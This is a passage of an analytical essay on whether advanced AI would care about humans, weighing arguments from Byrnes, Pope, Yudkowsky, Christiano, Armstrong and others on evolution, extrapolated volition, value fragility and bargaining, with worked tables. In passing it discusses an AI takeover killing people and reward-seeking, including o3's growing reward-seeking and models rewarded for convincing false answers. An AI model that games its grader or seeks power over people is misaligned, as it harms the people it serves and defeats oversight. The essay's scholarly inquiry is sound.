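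In posts from 2025, Byrnes defended the missing-machinery argument for AI that learns mainly by reinforcement. He traces human compassion to innate drives in older parts of the brain, which reward us for things like another person's happiness or approval. He accepts that language models get much of their decent behaviour from imitating people, but he expects the most powerful future systems to learn mainly by reinforcement, as brains do. He expects those systems to be ruthless unless their designers work out how to write something like those drives into the reward.

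Pope and Byrnes can therefore both be right about the systems they describe. They disagree largely about how much of an advanced AI's motives will come from imitation and how much from reinforcement. Reinforcement's role has been growing, which favours Byrnes's view, and the growth of reward-seeking in o3 shows that reinforcement can change what a model responds to after it has learned from human text. But a grader can reward considerate behaviour as well as finished tasks. It is still unresolved whether an AI trained this way would come to care about people or only about the grade.

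### Is training like evolution?

Yudkowsky often supports the prediction with an analogy. Natural selection "trained" humans only to pass on their genes, but we ended up wanting other things, such as ice cream, which didn't exist when our tastes evolved. Developers who train an AI to be helpful may likewise get one with different goals, and they may not find out until it has the power to pursue them.

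Pope objects that this compares the wrong things. Evolution works on the genome, which sets up the brain's learning process and reward circuits but does not directly set what a person values. Ancestors who ate sugar and fat had more children, so we inherited circuits that reward eating both. When someone today eats ice cream, those circuits respond and the person comes to want more of it. Pope sees ancestral and modern people as two groups that learned separately, one rewarded for catching gazelles and the other for eating ice cream, with each coming to like what it was rewarded for. The usual story instead treats humanity as one system that learned to want gazelle meat and then behaved oddly in a new environment. Pope concludes that developers should not reward AIs for bad actions.

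Barnett and colleagues add that the genome holds very little information compared with the brain, so evolution has only coarse control over what people want. Gradient descent, the standard method of training a network, adjusts every parameter directly. They think training is more like upbringing than evolution. A child raised in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

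These objections greatly weaken the analogy as a reason to think that training *can't* work. But Pope admits that his advice is hard to follow, because developers often use a trained network to hand out rewards and don't know exactly what it rewards. An AI that gets high marks for a convincing false answer is being rewarded for the wrong thing, as people are when they eat ice cream. The example of upbringing is also incomplete, because a child is born with a human brain, which usually includes a strong desire for other people's approval, and Byrnes argues that an AI might not have anything like that. Even with such a brain, medieval merchants who had learned from childhood that lending at interest was a sin found ingenious ways to do it.

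A further problem with using evolution to predict indifference is that natural selection produced care without aiming at anyone's welfare. Yudkowsky himself points out that it doesn't dull the pain of a dying animal, yet it produced creatures that love their children, mourn their friends and sometimes raise money for whales. If such a process can produce care as a by-product, the analogy gives us reason to think we can't easily foresee what an AI will want, but not that it will want nothing for us. Predicting indifference requires a further premise: either that care is rare among the possible by-products, which is the counting argument again, or that AI training lacks the conditions that produced care in us, which is the argument from missing machinery.

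### Would a little care be enough?

An AI might care about people slightly, rather than fully or not at all. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the use of human feedback in training, raised this possibility in a 2023 exchange with Soares. He argued that an AI that controlled the resources of many stars could keep humanity alive using perhaps a trillionth of them. Humans have mixed motives, and most of us give at least some weight to what weaker creatures want. If an AI's motives were similarly mixed, even a very slight concern of this kind might be enough to save us. But Christiano thought that an AI takeover could still kill most people, for example in the conflict that brought it about.

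Soares replied that even slight concern has to be for the right thing. Christiano's argument requires an AI that wants existing people to go on living roughly as they wish. Something else might satisfy a similar preference, such as creatures that resemble people but are easier to please. The 2025 book makes a similar point by recalling that humans turned wolves into dogs. Gyges quotes a sentence from it, "We would not be its favorite things, among all things it could create."

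Soares is right that an AI that liked *things of our kind* might replace us, but caring about individuals who already exist is a different and familiar attitude. People who love their dog don't usually exchange it for a better one. Wolves are also a more mixed example than they seem. People exterminated them across much of Europe and North America, then protected some of the survivors, with little sacrifice, once they were no longer much of a threat. That history fits Christiano's view that slight concern can save a species, and also his fear that the concern may come too late for most of its members.

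In 2024 Yudkowsky argued that an AI wouldn't spare us just because doing so would take little of its resources. The Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's light, so an AI that built solar collectors all around the sun would lose almost nothing by leaving a gap for us. Yudkowsky compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77. Arnault wouldn't send it just because you asked, even though it was the same tiny fraction of his fortune, then about $170 billion.

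An AI would need a reason to spare us, even if doing so took very little. If it had no concern for us, it would close the gap to capture the last fraction of the sunlight. But Christiano assumed that the AI would care about us a little, and the comparison with Arnault doesn't rule that out. Arnault may refuse to give a stranger $77, but presumably he would also refuse to kill a stranger for $77. Most people think that taking what someone needs to live is much worse than not giving them a present. Expecting an AI to make the same distinction without evidence would be self-projection, though.

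The odds in the example with 20 features also improve if partial care counts. Suppose people survive if at least 18 of the features are right. With coin flips, the chance of survival rises from one in a million to about one in 5,000, which is still tiny. With training that gets each feature right 95% of the time, the chance rises from 36% to 92%. Christiano's argument therefore helps much more if training is already fairly good at instilling care than if it leaves care to chance.

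But the features may not be interchangeable. An AI with 19 of them right might care deeply about human happiness but not at all about what people want, and so keep us all permanently drugged. It would not be indifferent to us, but we might be worse off than if it were.

### Indifference among people

Humans can be indifferent to people too. Some psychopaths seem to feel no pity, and Yudkowsky suggests that they have empathy without sympathy, much like the machine he imagines. Ordinary people can also switch off their sympathy. He notes that two sides in a war may keep killing each other while a bystander winces at the dead children on both sides.

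A commenter under Barnett and colleagues' essay called alien preferences "a red herring". The commenter thought the risk of disaster would also be high if one human became superintelligent, because that person would have preferences, probably selfish ones, that the rest of us don't share. Barnett and colleagues had argued that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to them, but someone can agree with that and still reject both.

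Even if training on human text puts an AI well inside the human range, it might resemble a person who would harm us for a modest gain. Evidence that AIs are like us makes them more likely to care about us only to the extent that people with the same power would. Belrose, who is far more optimistic than Yudkowsky, expects future AIs to be "much more aligned than humans" because developers will have far more control over them than anyone has over another person. Her argument doesn't rely on likeness either, and if she is right, the AIs that treat us best may differ from us a good deal.

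## Which arguments still need people to share values?

Even if developers could control an AI as closely as Belrose expects, somebody would have to decide what it should want. People disagree about abortion, God and how to share money, so there may not be one set of human values for an AI to serve.

Yudkowsky also used psychic unity to argue that one AI could act for all of humanity. That argument required people to agree, or at least to come to agree after enough thought, whereas his argument that empathy will fail for AI needed only the relative premise. People's similarity to each other, compared with other possible minds, does not ensure that they will agree, just as it did not settle the earlier dispute about eating animals.

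### The obvious reason for hope

Yudkowsky had told Davis that *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* was not groundwork for a shared human morality. Five weeks later, in *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky (2008) used psychological unity in nearly that way. He argues that the word "right" stands for an enormous calculation that we all use but nobody can write down. It covers whether everyone survived, is happy and controls their own life, along with much else, and it includes every argument that would change our minds. We can therefore be wrong about what is right, just as we can about a sum. If a pill made you want to kill people, killing them would still be wrong, because by "wrong" you mean the result of the calculation you use now.

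None of this requires two people to agree. The difficulty comes when they argue, because they may be doing different calculations. Yudkowsky sees "much cause to hope for overlap and coherence" among neurologically intact humans, and calls their psychological unity the obvious reason for it. But he leaves open whether two people who knew all the facts and had a million years to think would be much closer in their views than they are in a heated argument.

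Yudkowsky imagines three people who find a pie. If all three are human, the idea of taking a third each will occur to all of them. If one is a psychopath who insists on the whole pie, the others may still reach a settlement through politics or game theory, but he says this is not the same as agreeing on values. He also says a third each would still be fair, whatever the psychopath thinks.

In a second post from the same day, five people find a pie and one of them, Dennis, says it is fair for him to have all of it. Yudkowsky thinks the other four should give him a fifth and hold him off by force if he tries to take more. He similarly takes an individual right, such as the right to keep your wallet, to mean that a passer-by should help you against a mugger and that anyone else who comes along should approve. In practice, this requires enough people on your side, but the mugger doesn't have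 to agree. Yudkowsky also doesn't think a majority settles what is right, since it would have been right to help slaves escape even when nobody on Earth objected to slavery.

An argument in a post from August 2008 needs more agreement between people. Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't. To really disagree, they must be talking about the same thing, so their moral calculations must be similar enough to give the same answer about abortion when done correctly. If the correct answers differ, Bob and Sally only think they disagree. They are like a paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser, which do different things but have nothing to argue about.

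Yudkowsky advises against saying that another human being doesn't share our moral frame of reference. He suggests that even a psychopath shares it if, once fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that cured him. A commenter asked whether Yudkowsky would also tell gay people that they would take a pill to change their orientation if fully informed. Brigandt's complaint about "normal" humans applies here too, because a claim that all intact humans would agree means little if we can treat anyone who disagrees as damaged.

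Yudkowsky admits that present-day moral disputes are poor evidence about how much people would agree in the end. Better information might settle some disputes, but it might also reveal disagreement between people who seemed to agree. How much people would agree in the end matters a great deal to someone trying to build a friendly AI, but Yudkowsky asks whether it makes much difference to anyone else's daily life.

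### What would humanity want?

By then Yudkowsky had already proposed a goal for such an AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he suggested that it begin by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him. Or suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as something Fred would want if he were more like the person he wishes he were.

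The proposal does not need everyone to agree. In Yudkowsky's account, coherence increases with the number of people who want something and with how strongly and clearly they want it. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a mild, confused one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves will probably care enormously about cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not to fill our lives with cheesecake now. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down safely rather than guess.

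So the proposal could be safe even if psychic unity is false, provided the AI could tell that people didn't agree. But it needs some agreement to be useful, and how much depends on the task. Almost everyone would want to prevent human extinction, but there may be no comparable agreement about what to do with the rest of the galaxy. One LessWrong commenter expected the extrapolated wishes of all humanity to contain nothing of real interest.

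Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of this while writing the paper. He began to worry that if every change needed broad agreement, humanity might never escape the programmers' first design. He therefore wanted a sufficiently strong majority to be able to rewrite the system completely. He supported compromise over ordinary rules, but not over the rules for making rules. This makes shared values more important, because such a majority could also remove the minority's protections.

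He also tries to show that people with opposed values could accept the same procedure. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are clever enough to build such an AI and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew building one. They would tell him to extrapolate his present opinions rather than trust them, and to include the whole world. They would then have to take the same advice themselves.

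But the imaginary terrorists accept this procedure partly because they expect that, with enough thought, everyone will see the truth of Islam. Yudkowsky would rather they didn't see the result in advance, because they might learn that everyone becomes an atheist and be tempted to interfere. The two sides agree on the procedure but predict opposite results. At least one of them is wrong, and might withdraw its consent on finding out.

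### King Francis wanted Milan too

Phil Goetz, who had objected to the petunia comparison, argued in 2010 that human values already differ about as much as values can. While reading the memoirs of the actor George Hamilton and the film producer Robert Evans, he noticed two ways in which rich and famous people value things. Someone who loves vintage cars can enjoy them whatever anybody else owns. But someone who wants the longest yacht can be satisfied only if all the others are shorter, so even an AI that gave everyone a yacht could not satisfy everyone who wanted the longest.

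Film stars' memoirs are weak evidence about people in general because, as commenters pointed out, people who become celebrities probably care more about status than most. But Goetz's argument only requires that some people care about rank for its own sake, and some clearly do. One commenter suggested that the North Korean dictator Kim Jong Il would rather be supreme in a poor, closed country than richer but less important in an open one.

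Another commenter replied that human ideas of heaven are similar compared with the futures that other creatures might dream of. This relative premise may well be true, but it doesn't answer Goetz, because people who want similar things can still come into conflict. King Francis I of France reportedly said that he and the Emperor Charles V agreed perfectly because both wanted Milan, and they repeatedly went to war over it.

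The universality premise doesn't answer his objection either. If everyone has the same machinery for ambition, everyone may want to come first, and only one person can. An AI that is to serve us all needs people to want compatible *outcomes*, but universality implies at most that they have the same kinds of desire, so psychic unity isn't enough to support its second use.

Some of Goetz's readers suggested giving more people status by holding many more contests, with a champion for every dish and every style of dancing, or by creating artificial people for everyone to outrank. Others thought that people who understood the problem would settle for something other than being first. Goetz objected that an AI that corrects people's deepest goals first isn't serving the goals they have. Yudkowsky can reply that his proposal leaves out only desires people would want left out, such as Fred's hatred,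 but someone who is proud of their ambition would want it to count.

### Does further thought bring people together?

Yudkowsky's proposal relies on people becoming more alike, or at least easier to reconcile, as they learn and reflect. Armstrong (2014), in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, argues that they may diverge instead. He accepts that humans are close together in the space of possible minds, but thinks this applies much more to their everyday decisions than to their large ones.

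If you know that someone is a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, a libertarian or a utilitarian, you know very little about how kind they are to the people around them, but more about how they vote and which charities they support. If they had complete power over the universe, their ideology might be the most useful thing to know about them. Armstrong thinks that one person's paradise would nearly always be hell for the others. Making people more like the people they wish they were could strengthen these ideals, so he suggests finding out what humanity agrees on before extrapolating.

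A commenter replied that an AI could extrapolate in a way that mostly avoids this. It would work out what a person would choose if they really expected the consequences that the AI expects, rather than telling a simulated fundamentalist that God doesn't exist and recording the angry answer. Abstract ideals would then count only as far as they applied to concrete situations that someone could live through. A Marxist who had to picture an ordinary week in the perfect society might want to change much of it. That is plausible, but another commenter pointed out that social pressure can make people behave alike without making them want the same things. If so, testing ideals against everyday situations could hide the differences without removing them.

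People also disagree about how deep present disagreements go. The blogger Ozy has written that conservatives would see Ozy as "an incomprehensible moral mutant", and that the two sides differ in their goals, not just in how to reach them. Scott Alexander replied in his 2018 essay *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* that such differences are less basic than they look. Wei Dai, by contrast, had complained in 2012 that people arguing about politics on LessWrong seldom acknowledged that others might just want different things. One commenter thought this was because people with unpopular values keep quiet to avoid being attacked, which would mean that there is more disagreement than we hear.

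A commenter on *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* thought Yudkowsky was inferring from psychological unity that people's values would converge, and offered people with Asperger's syndrome as a counterexample. The inference is doubtful even for people with identical minds. In 2004 Yudkowsky imagined a hunter-gatherer, Fred, who studies for years until he can write the code of a friendly AI. Which AI Fred wrote would probably depend on chance events along the way. If one man can reach different answers from the same starting point, so can two people with identical minds.

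### Compromise without agreement

People who never agree on values can still make a deal. One of Goetz's commenters proposed dividing the universe into equal parts, running each according to one person's wishes, and letting the parts trade. The Milky Way alone has at least 100 billion stars, about twelve for each person alive. Almost everybody would be far better off than they are now, even if no two people shared any values.

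This would work best for people who care mainly about their own lives. Someone who thinks nobody anywhere should be tortured will not be content with twelve stars where nobody is tortured. Yudkowsky raises a different objection, that starting with individual wishes would be impossible to undo. Humanity could decide together to give each person a separate domain, but the owners might never be able to recombine them. Someone would also have to decide in advance who counts as an individual. A six-month-old baby has no plan to become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only what is in the baby's mind might produce an extremely clever infant.

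The terms of a deal also depend on what would happen without one. In the simplest version of a solution the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal saves. Suppose Dennis and another person would fight over a pie, and the fight would leave Dennis with 60% of it, leave the other person with 20%, and ruin the remaining 20%. They should then agree on 70% for Dennis and 30% for the other person. If neither would get anything without a deal, they should take half each. The split depends heavily on who would win the fight, but not on whether their values are alike. An AI that made such a deal on everyone's behalf would have to decide what to assume would happen without it, and people could disagree about that too.

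A paperclip maximiser could make the same deal Dennis did, for the same reasons. Joe Carlsmith suggested in a 2024 series of essays that AI risk is largely a more intense form of a problem people already have, which is how to keep a balance of power among agents who want different things. He thinks our ethical and political traditions can teach us something about it. But if compromise is what protects people from one another, an AI too powerful to need compromise is dangerous for the same reason an all-powerful human would be.

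### If small differences are disastrous

Carlsmith also asked why people who would not trust an AI with slightly wrong values are willing to trust other humans. One possible answer is that only a being with a human heart could have good values, though he thinks this may be unfair to dolphins and bonobos. A human heart also doesn't guarantee good values, since Stalin had one. He expects some people to reply impatiently that AI is about to kill us all, so it is pointless to argue about whose values it should have. That may be good advice about what to work on first, but it doesn't explain why other humans should be trusted more than the AI.

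The question is hard for anyone who thinks human values are *fragile*, meaning that a powerful AI whose values differ slightly from ours would produce a future we would find worthless. The same should then be true of a person with the same power and slightly different values. If we could live happily in the future such a person would choose, then an AI doesn't have to match us exactly either.

We can use three quantities to see what the relative premise contributes. Let *h* be the typical difference between two people's values, and *a* the typical difference between a person's values and an AI's. Let *t* be the largest difference you could tolerate in someone with complete power over the future.

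- If *t* is smaller than *h*, other people's values would be disastrous for you, and so would the AI's.
- If *t* is between *h* and *a*, you could live with other people's values but not with the AI's.
- If *t* is larger than *a*, you could live with either.

The relative premise is that *h* is much smaller than *a*. This makes the middle case easier to believe, but it doesn't determine where *t* is. The range between *h* and *a* is wide if *a* is a hundred times *h*, but *t* would have to fall within a narrow gap if *a* is only 1.2 times *h*, as in one of the earlier examples with 40 dimensions. If Armstrong is right, *h* also grows as people extrapolate their ideals.

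How much difference we can tolerate depends on the kind of difference. Suppose you and someone else give every possible future a score out of 100, and your scores never differ by more than 2 points. The other person then picks their favourite future:

- They score your favourite at most 2 points lower than you do.
- They score their own favourite at least as high as yours.
- You score their favourite at most 2 points lower than they do.

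So you lose at most 4 points, however powerful the other person is. Small differences can be disastrous only if there is some future that the two of you score very differently. Values that nearly match only in familiar situations may therefore be fragile. Armstrong's Marxist and libertarian, for example, behave alike at dinner but want opposite universes.

In 2004, Yudkowsky made a related distinction between copying human drives imprecisely and leaving them out. He imagines that human psychology has 245 drives and that programmers give an AI rough copies of ten. He tells the reader to forget the "minor mismatch" between the copies and the originals and think about the 235 missing drives. An AI without those might protect us from harm by taking away our liberty.

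An invented example shows how different the two kinds of error can be. Suppose a woman cares about freedom and comfort and needs some of each. If *f* is the share of resources that goes to freedom and *c* is the share that goes to comfort, the value of a future to her is

*f*^0.6 × *c*^0.4

Because the two parts multiply, a future that lacks either one is worthless to her. She does best by spending 60% on freedom and 40% on comfort. The table compares this with what she would get if someone else decided.

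| Who decides | Freedom | Comfort | Value to her, relative to her own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| A person who somewhat prefers comfort | 40% | 60% | 92% |
| A person who greatly prefers comfort | 10% | 90% | 47% |
| An AI that cares very little about comfort | 99% | 1% | 31% |
| An AI that doesn't care about comfort | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, she loses only 8% to somebody with the opposite priorities, but in the last row she loses everything to an AI that lacks one drive. Under the universality premise, all people have the same drives and differ only in how strong those drives are, so nobody's ideal future will leave one out completely. The relative premise, that people are close together, doesn't guarantee this, since a single missing drive might be a tiny part of a mind.

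This works only if people want the drives satisfied for everyone. A selfish ruler also cares about comfort, but only their own. The result also depends on multiplying the terms for freedom and comfort. If the woman instead added 0.6 × *f* to 0.4 × *c*, she would want everything spent on freedom, and the AI that cared nothing for comfort would suit her perfectly.

We can now say which views about fragility and human similarity fit together.

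| How fragile are values? | How similar are people's values? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Any small difference is disastrous | Identical after enough thought | There is one target for an AI, and it must hit it exactly |
| Any small difference is disastrous | Slightly different | Another person's values would be disastrous too, so people need compromise or limits on power |
| A missing drive is disastrous, but a moderate difference in strength is not | Everyone has the same drives, in moderately different strengths, and wants them satisfied for all | An AI needs every drive but doesn't have to match anyone exactly |
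| Small differences are tolerable | Slightly different | People could live with one another's values, or with those of an AI that narrowly missed, but perhaps not with those of a very different AI |

Nobody can consistently hold that any small difference in values is disastrous, that people's values differ slightly, and that an AI with one person's values would be good for everyone. It is also inconsistent to excuse a difference in values between two people but treat the same difference between a person and an equally powerful AI as fatal.

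The first row requires people to agree about outcomes as well as have the same machinery, which is much more than universality. The third requires something close to universality, plus concern for others. The second and fourth require neither. The argument that empathy will fail for AI is compatible with all four, because people can understand one another without wanting compatible things, as Francis understood what Charles wanted.
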